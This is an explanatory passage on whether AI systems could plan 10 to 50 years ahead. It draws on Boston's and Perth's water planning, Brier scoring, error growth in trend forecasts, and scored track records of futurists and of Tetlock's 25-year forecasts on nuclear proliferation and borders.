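# Planning 10 to 50 Years Ahead with AI: Forecast Accuracy and the Correction of Long Plans

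## What a plan over decades is, and how it differs from a forecast

Long-range planning means choosing actions now for results ten or more years away. Governments and utilities do it when they build reservoirs, railways or power stations. They rely on forecasts that nobody can check for years, and the people who draw up a plan have usually left before the results come in. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now make forecasts and carry out long tasks on their own, so it has become a practical question whether one could plan 10 to 50 years ahead, and whether it would detect and correct its mistakes along the way.

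A forecast states what will happen by a given date, ideally with a probability. A plan is a set of present and later actions chosen to reach a goal, and it depends on forecasts and assumptions. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a section of an OTexts online textbook, says that businesses often confuse the two, and it describes planning as finding the actions that would make the forecast match the goal. A successful plan may therefore make a forecast false. If a city expects a shortage and prevents it, the forecast may still have been sound. The planner needs a conditional forecast of what will happen if the city takes a particular action or does nothing.

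A fixed plan sets every action at the start, such as building a dam by 1990 and a pipeline by 2005. A decision rule makes later actions depend on what the planner observes, such as starting the pipeline only once average demand over five years passes a certain figure. Most real plans mix the two. A decision rule still requires forecasts of how long the pipeline will take to build and how fast demand could grow during construction, but it doesn't require an accurate forecast for a date fifty years away.

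### A water supply for 2026, chosen in 1976

Suppose a planner in 1976 must choose the water supply a city will have in 2026. Boston in the United States and Perth in Australia faced a similar problem and left good records.

The planner could know some things in advance. Everyone who would be over 50 in 2026 was already alive, and life tables gave a fair idea of how many would survive, though not of how many would move in or out. Large dams also last. According to *Supply and Demand Management of Greater Boston's Water System* (Das, 2007), a state board recommended Boston's Quabbin Reservoir in 1922, and it was full by 1946. It is still the region's main source, according to a river basin analysis by the Massachusetts Water Resources Authority (MWRA, 2026). So a Boston planner in 1976 could count on Quabbin's 412 billion gallons of storage and see that another source of that size might take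 25 years to complete.

Water use per person was much harder to predict. It depended on toilets and washing machines that nobody had yet designed, on leaks, on prices and on which factories would close. Water forecasts tend to get this wrong. A study of 61 Californian suppliers, summarised in Aquafornia's *Water demand projection accuracy and demand management trends in California cities* (2025), found that they had overestimated demand by an average of 25% five years ahead and 74% twenty years ahead. Most of the error came from assumptions about use per person, and less came from population estimates. Actual use per person fell by 1.9% a year between 2000 and 2020, or about a third in all.

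Politics was no easier. The Massachusetts legislature authorised a scheme in 1967 and again in 1970 to divert spring floods from the Connecticut River into Quabbin. A coalition then formed against the scheme, and the state of Connecticut threatened to sue.

Around 1970, the weather systems that bring rain to Perth moved towards the pole (Sadler, 2009). This shift was the most important fact about the future the city's planners were preparing for, but nobody knew it had happened. The dry years that followed looked like an ordinary drought of a kind already in the records.

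### Poor forecasts with revision, good forecasts without it

Boston's water demand forecasts were much too high. Studies from the 1960s to the 1980s projected that by 2020 the region would need 70 million gallons a day on top of a base demand of 340 million, according to MWRA's yearly conservation report (2026). Actual demand in 2020 was 196 million, less than half the projected total. Under a fixed plan built on those studies, the region would have diverted a river for water it did not need.

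The city escaped because its planners changed their plan. In November 1986 the authority's board voted to try conservation for three years, mainly by repairing leaks, fitting water-saving devices and teaching people to use less. Demand fell from 326 million gallons a day in 1987 (as high as 338 million by other accounts) to 285 million in 1990. For the first time in over twenty years, it was below the system's safe yield of 300 million, the amount the reservoirs can reliably supply through a severe drought. The programme continued, and in 2025 demand was 204 million.

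The programme's contribution to the fall is less certain. Joyce (1994), in *The New England Drought Study*, a report for the US Army Corps of Engineers, called for research to separate the effect of conservation from the effects of water prices and a depressed economy. The board may have been partly lucky, but it had committed itself only to a trial and could have returned to the river option in 1990 if demand had kept rising.

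Joyce and the Boston planners also worked out a decision rule for later years. Managers would watch demand and supply, and would begin studies, conservation measures or building work only as a threshold drew near. They tried the rule on four scenarios for 2012, with demand between 230 and 340 million gallons a day. All four were too high. The five-year average was 218 million in 2009 and 204 million in 2016. Under a rule of this kind, overestimating demand doesn't lead to unneeded building, because managers don't build unless the threshold is near.

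The same city had the opposite experience earlier, when the forecast was roughly right but the follow-up failed. The board that recommended Quabbin in 1922 had worked from projections to 1970, and withdrawals passed the enlarged system's safe yield in the mid-1960s or so, which is close for a forecast made more than forty years ahead. The region then drew more than the safe yield for almost twenty years while new supplies were studied and authorised but not built. After two dry years in the late 1980s, it came close to a drought warning.

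In Perth the forecast was good in a weaker sense, because it was reasonable given what anyone knew. Engineers calculated the water system's yield as if the climate of the previous 50 years would hold for the next 30 to 50, and they accepted that the city would need water restrictions in one year out of ten. Ruprecht, Bates and Stokes (1996) reported in *Climate Variability and Water Resources Workshop* that when planners repeated the calculation using only the climate of the latest two decades, the result was restrictions in four years out of ten.

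Conditions then got worse. Water Corporation, the state utility, reports in *Wet winter belies true impact of declining streamflow to Perth dams* that average flow into the dams fell from 420 billion litres a year before the 1970s to 76 billion since 2010. CoastAdapt's *Rainfall decline precipitates climate change adaptation* gives a lower starting point, 338 billion, and under 100 billion for recent years. Rainfall fell by only 15 to 20%, but flow fell much more because dry ground soaks up most of the rain before it reaches a river. Dams supplied 88% of Perth's water in the 1960s, according to Water Corporation's *How our water sources have changed*. A fixed plan from 1976 that kept relying on them would have failed badly.

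Perth coped with falling rainfall by revising its water plans more than once, though late. It restricted water use in the late 1970s and relied increasingly on groundwater. After climate scientists forecast lower rainfall in 1987, its engineers amended their plans to allow for a slow decline up to 2040. The change was controversial at the time, but by 1996 they had learned that rainfall had already fallen to the level they expected for 2040. Planners had considered seawater an option for some time after 2020, but the first desalination plant was supplying the city in 2006, according to The Conversation's *Drought-proofing Perth*.

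### Three meanings of "horizon"

The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and learning whether it was right. A forecast made in 1976 about demand in 2026 has a horizon of fifty years. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, counts forecasts of ten years or more as long-range.

A plan's span is the period its actions cover, which can differ from the period covered by the forecasts it relies on. Boston's 2018 water master plan sets out capital needs for the forty years to 2058, but it relies on growth projections that stop at 2040. The authority expects to publish an updated plan in January 2027. Decisions within one plan also require knowledge of different periods. A crew repairing a leaky main needs to know little about 2058, but whoever commissions a dam has to rely on expectations about the whole period, because a dam takes decades to deliver and can't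 sensibly be undone.

The task time horizon, a measure used in testing AI systems, is the length of task that a system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A system with a task time horizon of 40 hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person a working week. But the system might finish one of these tasks in an afternoon, and someone could check the result the next morning, so the measure doesn't indicate whether the system could keep a plan on course until 2076.

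### Probabilities, base rates and scores

A forecast that demand will "probably" stay below 300 million gallons a day is harder to score later than one that gives a probability, such as 90%. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if demand stays below that level and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Scores are averaged over many forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

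The score is named after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, also added in the squared gap for the event not happening, so his scale runs from 0 to 2 and the two results above would be 0.02 and 1.62. He wanted a measure that gave forecasters no reason to shade their views. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

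*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. With a true chance of 70%, an honest 70% earns 0.21 on average, and a bold 100% earns 0.30.

The natural starting point for a forecast is the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in comparable cases. Brier's paper includes ten real forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of those occasions. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on the scale used here. The actual forecaster scored 0.095, so he clearly knew something beyond the base rate. Choosing comparable cases is difficult, however. Perth's chance of restrictions was 10% a year based on fifty years of climate records and 40% based on the last twenty, and no one could tell in 1976 that the shorter record would be the better guide.

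Small yearly risks also add up over a long plan. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, use the actuaries' formula, in which an event with a yearly chance *f* has a 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T* chance of happening at least once in *T* years. Boston sizes its water supply by the drought of the 1960s, which Das estimates would occur less than once in 300 years. If the yearly chance were exactly one in 300, the chance of at least one such drought in fifty years would be about 15%. The formula assumes that each year is independent of the last, but Ruprecht and colleagues found that dry years around Perth tend to come in long runs.

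A good Brier score depends on both calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so with perfect calibration, events given 90% happen nine times in ten. Resolution is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. In a worked example by Kolassa with 64 forecasts, the events given 75% happened in 9 cases out of 12, which is perfect calibration, but those given 0% happened in 2 out of 8. Over the whole set, miscalibration adds 0.012 to the score, resolution subtracts 0.061, and the uncertainty of the events themselves accounts for the remaining 0.249, giving 0.199 after rounding. A forecaster who always quotes the correct base rate has perfect calibration but no resolution, and is little help in telling a city that will run short from one that won't.

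All of this works best with many forecasts and quick answers. The 1976 planner has few forecasts and waits half a century to check some of them. A single score of 0.81 proves very little, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 90% will get that score one time in ten. A forecast can also be accurate but useless. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. For Boston's planners, a forecast much rougher than the exact demand in 2026 would have been enough, as long as it showed whether demand would be above or below 300 million gallons a day.

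### What counts as an AI planner

An AI planner is an AI system that chooses or recommends actions meant to produce results years or decades later. A water agency might ask such a system to compare a dam with a conservation programme, then decide for itself. It might have the system draft the whole plan and propose changes every year, with an elected board to approve them. Or it might hand the job to an agent that awards contracts, orders works and changes the plan by itself. Ordinary planning software does not count as an AI planner. Boston's planners in the early 1990s used a simulation program, STELLA II, to see how the reservoirs would behave under different levels of demand, but people supplied the scenarios and made the choices.

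Whether an AI advises or acts alone matters most when a problem goes unnoticed, as it did in Perth. If the AI only advises, the agency's engineers can still come to suspect that an apparent drought is a lasting drop in rainfall. An agent working alone would have to suspect this unprompted, and then abandon a plan it had followed for years. No AI system has done this work for even ten years in any of these roles, so evidence on whether one could has to come from shorter tests and from what human planners have managed.

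## Why forecasts lose accuracy with distance

Forecast errors usually grow with the horizon. The Californian water suppliers' forecasts, for example, were off by about three times as much at twenty years as at five. Errors grow because random shocks accumulate and because the estimated trend may have been wrong from the start. In some systems, a tiny error in the starting data grows until it dominates the forecast. The process behind the trend can also change permanently, and people who hear a forecast may act on it and change the outcome.

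### Random shocks and an uncertain trend

Suppose a planner forecasts water demand by extending its past trend. Some shocks push demand off the trend temporarily, as when a wet summer reduces lawn watering that year but not the next. Other shocks last. A factory closure lowers demand below what it would have been in every later year, and the next shock adds to that change. A quantity that has a steady trend and whose shocks all last in this way is called a random walk with drift.

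Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far a trend forecast of such a quantity is likely to miss. They used logarithms, so that a change of 0.1 means roughly 10% whatever the starting level. Each year the log value *y* changes by a trend *μ* plus a random shock *n*, which averages zero and has standard deviation *s*. After *t* years,

*y*ₜ = *y*₀ + *μt* + (*n*₁ + … + *n*ₜ).

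The forecaster doesn't know *μ*, and estimates it as the average yearly change over the past *m* years. If *μ̂* is that estimate, the forecast is *y*₀ + *μ̂t*, and it misses by

error = *t*(*μ* − *μ̂*) + (*n*₁ + … + *n*ₜ).

Variances of independent quantities add, so the *t* future shocks together have variance *s*²*t*. The estimated trend is an average of *m* yearly changes and has variance *s*²/*m*. Multiplying it by *t* multiplies its variance by *t*². The past shocks that distorted the estimate are independent of the future ones, so the two parts simply add:

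error variance = *s*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*).

When a forecast projects a past trend forward, its expected squared error has two parts. The part due to shocks grows in proportion to time. The part due to uncertainty about the trend grows with the square of time, and it becomes the larger of the two once the forecast extends further ahead than the record goes back. Farmer and Lafond credit an earlier version of this result to Sampson in 1991.

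With *s* = 0.1 and a record of 20 years, the variance ten years ahead is 0.01 × (10 + 5) = 0.15. The standard deviation is 0.39, or a factor of about 1.5, so the outcome has about a two-in-three chance of falling between the forecast divided by 1.5 and the forecast multiplied by 1.5. The factor rises to 2.1 at 25 years and 3.8 at 50 years, when the uncertain trend accounts for more than two-thirds of the variance. Even if a planner knew the trend exactly, the factor at 50 years would be 2.0, because past data cannot remove future shocks.

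### The test on technology costs

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, by making the forecasts that someone could have made in past years. For each possible starting year, they estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes and forecast every later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's recent volatility so that they could pool the results.

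The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because the shocks were not independent, and an unusually good year for costs tended to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond got a close match at nearly all horizons by letting 63% of each year's shock carry over into the following year's change. But they chose that figure because it matched, and estimates from the individual technologies averaged only about 25%. The test therefore supports the formula's account of how errors grow with distance more strongly than its estimate of their exact size.

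With the 63% carry-over, the worked example looks worse:

| Years ahead | Error factor, independent shocks | Error factor, 63% carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 3.8 | 6.0 |

The bottom row is an extrapolation, since the main test stopped at 20 years. The test was easier than real forecasting because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, a choice they could make only with the complete records.

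Adding a plausible cause to the model does not help much either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares trend forecasts of a technology's cost with forecasts based on how much of it the world has produced. The production-based forecasts were only slightly better. When one method missed badly, the other usually did too, and in the same direction.

### Sensitivity to starting conditions

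A small mistake about today's value stays small in a random walk but multiplies in a chaotic system. Weather is the standard example. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows eightfold in 15 days and 64-fold in 30, and halving the initial error extends the forecast by only five days.

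The "butterfly effect" in its strict sense limits forecasts even more. The smallest errors grow fastest, so each improvement in measurement extends the range of accurate forecasts by less than the one before, and eventually by almost nothing.

Vonich and Hakim searched for the starting conditions that would make GraphCast, an AI weather model, best reproduce the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. But the search relied on knowing the outcome, and nobody yet knows how to find such starting conditions in real time. When they put the same starting conditions into a second model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at 21%, so much of the adjustment was probably making up for GraphCast's own faults. Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026),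 adjusted the model instead of the starting conditions and got about the same improvement, so a better fit to the past doesn't show whether the data or the model was at fault.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why AI models forecast the weather so well. Their training data leave out most small, fast motions, so the models learn the average effect of those motions without the errors that grow from them. The version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward a day at a time stays skilful for 9.3 days. The version that moves forward an hour at a time has to account for more of the fast motion and stays skilful for 2.0 days. The same pattern appeared in a small mathematical system with slow and fast variables, where a model trained on every detail forecast the slow variables about seven times less accurately than one trained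 on occasional snapshots of the slow variables alone.

Planners rarely need detailed forecasts. Perth's water utility needs to know the average flow into its dams over many years, not whether it will rain on a particular day in 2076. Chaos makes the daily forecast impossible. If the climate stays the same, chaos is a much smaller obstacle to forecasting the average, which depends on conditions that change slowly, such as the usual path of winter weather systems.

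### Regime change

The error formula treats the trend as fixed, so it makes no allowance for a regime change, which is a lasting break in the process that produced the past data. Perth had such a break. If the trend shifts by three percentage points a year just after the forecast, that alone puts the forecast out by a factor of 2.1 after 25 years, as much as the ordinary error in the worked example with independent shocks. A longer horizon leaves more time for a break to happen and for its effects to build up.

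A possible break also makes it less reliable to use a longer record, the usual remedy for an uncertain trend. The older years may belong to a climate that has ended, as in Perth. A forecast from a short record adjusts to a break sooner but is noisier. In the technology data, Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave smaller errors, up to the 16 years they tried, about as expected if the trends were stable. They knew of several breaks in the data and left them in, but the breaks were not large or common enough to spoil the forecasts. Those data covered costs that were mostly falling, so it would be rash to extend the finding to rainfall or politics.

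Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) concludes from three decades of professional economists' productivity forecasts that breaks in a trend are hard to see while they are happening. In the 1990s, believers in a "new economy" were right years before the data supported them, though some of their projections still failed. The professional consensus is now for productivity growth of 1.8%, which is probably too low if AI delivers even half of what its proponents expect, but will look reasonable if it doesn't.

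### People reacting to the forecast

Unlike storms, people respond to forecasts about themselves, and their responses can change the outcome. A warning of water shortages may help prevent them, while a forecast of growth may lead a city to lay pipes and roads that attract builders. Social scientists call this reflexivity. The problem is greater for more distant forecasts because people have longer to respond.

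Better foresight for each person does not necessarily make an economy more predictable. *Bounded Foresight Equilibrium in Large Dynamic Economies with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) simulates two model economies. When the simulated agents looked further ahead, their reactions made the economy more variable, and forecasts one, two and three periods ahead became less accurate. Errors vanish only in the limit, as the agents' foresight becomes unlimited. These models are stylised, and a real economy may behave differently.

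Conditional forecasts deal with part of this problem, but the forecaster still has to predict how strongly people will respond, and that prediction is open to the same errors as any other forecast of behaviour.

### Small yearly risks over a long plan

Many things that can upset a plan, such as a war, a court ruling or a record drought, either happen or don't. If such an event has a yearly chance *f*, actuaries calculate the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years as 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A yearly chance of 1% becomes 22% over 25 years and 39% over 50.

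People often misjudge how a yearly risk accumulates. Some add the yearly risks, so a 1% yearly risk becomes 50% over 50 years and 100% over a century, when the correct figure for a century is 63%. Others carry the yearly figure forward almost unchanged. Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters who gave an event a 10% chance or more over five years mostly raised the figure too little for 10 and 25 years. They may have stuck too closely to their first number or believed that the yearly risk would fall.

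The same arithmetic gives plans low odds over long periods, because a plan usually needs several things to stay true at once. A Boston planner in 1976 who wanted to divert the Connecticut River was assuming, among other things, that demand would keep rising, that the courts would allow the diversion, and that no drought would be worse than that of the 1960s. If a plan rests on ten independent assumptions, each with a 2% chance of failing in any year, the chance that all ten survive one year is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. That chance falls to 13% over 10 years and 0.6% over 25 years. For all ten to have an even chance of surviving 25 years, each would need a less than 0.3% chance of failing in any year.

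Assumptions in a real plan are seldom independent. A single recession can lower demand, cut the budget and bring in a new government. If the ten assumptions always failed together, the plan would have an 82% chance of lasting 10 years intact and a 60% chance of lasting 25. Most plans fall between that case and full independence. A plan with fewer assumptions is also much more likely to last. With three independent assumptions at the same yearly risk, the chance of lasting 10 years intact is 55%. A plan can also survive a failed assumption if someone notices in time and can change the plan.

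### The case that long-range forecasting is impossible

Some scholars conclude that nobody can forecast politics or society decades ahead. As Tetlock and colleagues explain the argument, complex societies are so sensitive that tiny differences can send history down another path, and these differences are too small to measure or to pick out from the noise. Once that happens, nobody can tell whether stabilising forces will bring history back or self-reinforcing ones will drive it further away. On this view, any apparent skill at long-range forecasting is luck.

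The moderates in this debate accept that some of history works like this, but argue that not everything that matters to a planner depends on small accidents. The number of people over 50 in 2026, for instance, was largely settled by 1976. A forecaster also does not need to know the exact path if some force limits how far things can stray. Boston could not draw more than its reservoirs' safe yield forever, so one could have expected either more supply or less use without knowing which, or when. The moderates add that outside shocks are sometimes partly predictable. The sceptics can infer luck only where the earlier steps of their argument hold, and they have not shown that those steps hold everywhere.

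There is still disagreement about how fast accuracy decays and for which quantities. The rate varies widely from one quantity to another. The yearly shocks in Farmer and Lafond's data have a standard deviation of about 0.02 for the cost of milk in the United States and 0.38 for computer memory chips. With a 20-year record and independent shocks, their formula gives a 50-year error factor of 1.3 for milk and about 150 for memory chips. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, errors grew 2.5 times as fast for changes to national borders as for the spread of nuclear weapons.

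*Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) treats the loss of accuracy as a limit on what any method can achieve with given data. One example is a quantity that tends to return to its long-run average. If 95% of any departure from the average survives into the next year, today's value accounts for 36% of the variance ten years ahead, 8% at 25 years and less than 1% at 50. If only 30% survives, the share is 9% after one year and below 1% after two. Accuracy can also rise again at longer distances, as in a monthly series with a strong yearly cycle, where today's value is almost useless for forecasting six months ahead but accounts for more than 60% of the variance at twelve.

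*On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) proves that when the ceiling is close to zero, no forecasting procedure that uses the same data can do much better than the base rate. A very capable AI system would face the same ceiling unless it found new information. The base rate may still be good enough to plan with. A quantity that keeps returning to its average has a stable range, and an engineer can size a reservoir for that range without knowing how much water will arrive in any given year. A random walk has no stable range, and the forecast error keeps growing with distance.

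Tetlock and colleagues complain that both camps can explain away almost any result. Sceptics can dismiss a successful long-range forecast by calling the question easy or the period calm, and moderates can blame a failed one on the choice of topic, weak incentives or the wrong forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues propose that the two sides design studies together and state beforehand what they predict and how far they would change their minds if they lost. For example, sceptics might bet that expertise does not improve forecasts more than five years ahead, and moderates that it improves them a little.

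## How experts and futurists have done over 10 to 25 years

A large set of old forecasts, each with a date, a probability and a known outcome, would help settle the argument between sceptics and moderates, but hardly any such sets exist. Luke Muehlhauser searched for them in 2019 for Open Philanthropy, which forecasts the results of its own grants, and concluded that very little could be learned from the records he found.

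### What makes an old forecast a fair test

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, a forecaster expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but never said how accurate they had to be, so readers today can call the forecast right or wrong. In 1972, another forecaster wrote that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Anyone can check that forecast because scientists measure the concentration, although they still have to decide how near a miss counts as a success.

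A clearly worded forecast can still lack the data needed to check it. In 1967, a forecaster expected the United States to have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers who later checked the forecast found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

One remedy for vague wording is to name judges in advance. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, once had to predict whether either of two groups would produce convincing evidence for a new kind of nuclear reaction before 2019. Two named people would decide what counted as convincing, and three physicists would settle the matter if those two disagreed. The forecasters therefore had to predict the judges' decision as well as the physics. With a forecast about 2076, the judges might also die before they could decide.

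Few of the old forecasters gave probabilities. Someone whose predictions came true half the time was well calibrated if they were 50% confident and badly overconfident if they were 90% confident, and a word like "likely" could mean either. A hit rate also means little without a baseline, because anyone can be right by predicting that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. A fair test would compare the forecasts with a simple extension of past trends, or with a poll of educated people taken at the same time, but Muehlhauser seldom found either.

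The forecasters also had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, the people who made or paid for long-range studies never went back to check them, even the best-known ones.

Modern forecasting tournaments avoid most of these faults, but their questions close quickly. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, a large tournament in the 2010s, closed within one to six months. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at picking the more likely answer. Superforecasters, people selected for their past accuracy in such tournaments, did much better than chance and were about as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Their accuracy may therefore decline slowly, but results over one year are weak evidence of accuracy over 25.

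### Collections of technology forecasts

Several researchers have scored large collections of old technology forecasts. In a 2002 paper, Albright assessed the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that was among the most respected works of professional futurism. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) that about 45% of the book's forecasts proved accurate.

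Muehlhauser interprets Kahn and Wiener as 90 to 95% confident in their forecasts and calls them grossly overconfident. If they gave every forecast 90% and 45% came true, their Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Giving each forecast 45% would also have scored about 0.25.

Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but he doesn't think they were unable to make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true. If nearly half the developments on a list will happen, the list is a good guide to what a plan should be able to cope with, but a city that built a reservoir because of any one item would be taking a large gamble.

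Fye and colleagues published a larger evaluation in 2013 and were unusually open about how they had collected and judged the forecasts. Open Philanthropy then paid for a follow-up by Mullins, completed in 2018, that covered only long-range forecasts. Mullins registered the design beforehand, though the final source documents differed slightly from those planned.

One problem was that Mullins scored every forecast as a claim that some event would first happen in about a certain year. That method suits forecasts of inventions, but it works much less well for a 1977 forecast, also in the collection, that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. That forecast described a level in one year, not a first occurrence. Both studies also compared the results with random guessing, and Muehlhauser found neither comparison convincing. He advises against drawing major conclusions from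 the follow-up, but thinks other researchers could rescore its forecasts by a better method.

Karnofsky takes overall hit rates of 76% and 37% from the abstracts of two other papers. The gap could be due to better forecasters, easier questions or more lenient judges.

### The dispute over futurists

Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics replied that past thinkers had been bad at seeing so far ahead. To test this objection, he asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-20th century. They were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions, so choosing them did not favour successful forecasters.

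Arb's researchers gathered about a third of the three men's non-fiction and left out their fiction. They picked out the predictions about technology and, with help from contractors, marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They also rated how far each prediction departed from the conventional wisdom of its day. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without ambiguous cases | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
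|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964, Asimov wrote that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning a crewed expedition. He also foresaw people reading documents and books on telephone screens. He wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein got credit for predicting that nobody would invent time travel.

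Karnofsky calls the three men's overall record "mediocre" but far from hopeless. He finds Asimov impressive because so many of his correct predictions were detailed and not at all obvious. He also argues that today's AI forecasters should do better because they survey experts and train themselves in calibration, while the three writers were mostly guessing.

The figures depend on several choices. Counting the ambiguous cases as failures lowers the hit rates to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assumed that each undated one had the average horizon of that writer's dated predictions. Only 18 of the three men's predictions were technological, difficult, definitely dated and clearly right or wrong.

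Scorers can also disagree about a single sentence. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner", and Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years later. Arb marked the prediction incorrect, and a reader objected to this when Karnofsky posted his article on the discussion site LessWrong. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model repeat part of Arb's work on a newspaper article by Asimov. Arb and the model gave the same score to seven of the ten predictions that both had picked out. Spicer had already adjusted his instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, so independent scorers might agree less often.

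The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict in his own review. Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*, summarises it as an argument, against Karnofsky and Arb, that futurists have done quite badly. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and the best of those he could score was right about 10% of the time. He took the futurists' failures as evidence against the predictions of longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the distant future.

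The two reviews differ partly because they cover different people. Luu's futurists became known for bold visions of the future, often based on the assumption that some exponential trend would continue, while Arb's three writers made many cautious predictions. Luu was also stricter. He pointed out that a lucky guess would fail on a close reading if the forecaster had said the event would happen for a reason that turned out to be false.

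Scores for Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicts accelerating technological progress, vary widely. He has claimed that 86% of his predictions were right, while Luu put the figure at 7% for a list on Wikipedia. Other assessors went through the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. Karnofsky reports that they judged about as many of those for 2009 to be true as false, at least weakly, but that among those for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Kurzweil did much worse at twenty years than at ten. All these figures cover different lists and standards, but the comparison between 2009 and 2019 is fairly good because he made both sets of predictions in the same year.

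Neither reviewer had a baseline for comparison. Nobody asked ordinary educated people in 1964 what they expected of 2014, so we cannot tell whether a 44% hit rate on Asimov's topics reflected foresight. Luu found that people with better records tended to know their subjects in depth and examine their own mistakes closely, but he chose those people from memory, already knowing that they had done well.

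### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, was once close to the sceptics. In a 2015 book, he and Dan Gardner wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the very obvious and the occasional lucky hit. Tetlock already had some relevant forecasts, but most of the 25-year ones would not come due until 2022.

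Philip Tetlock collected long-range forecasts alongside a larger study of expert judgement, in which specialists struggled to beat people from other fields, or even simple base rates, over periods of up to about five years. In 1988, he asked 13 people which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, with at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he asked 34 people the same question, and also which countries' borders would change, through secession or through force or negotiation between states. He and his colleagues scored all the answers in 2022.

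Four of the 13 participants in 1988 counted as specialists on nuclear weapons because they said a good part of their careers had involved the subject. In 1997, specialists had to have written on their topic. Of the 34 participants that year, 11 were specialists on nuclear weapons and 9 on borders and secession, and some may have been both. The rest were well-educated generalists.

The researchers wanted questions that were neither impossible nor too easy to answer, so they left out countries such as Iceland that nobody expected to build a bomb. Participants considered 21 possible nuclear powers in each of two years. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. The researchers asked about India in one year and about Pakistan and North Korea in both, so the outcome was positive for 5 of the 42 questions, a base rate of 12% over 25 years. Borders changed in 9 of 40 cases,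 or 23%.

Tetlock and colleagues compared the participants with two simple rules. One gives every event a 0% chance, and the other gives every event the base rate for its topic and horizon. The second rule is hard to beat because it uses base rates that nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Topic and years ahead | Share that happened | Always 0% | Base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
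|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

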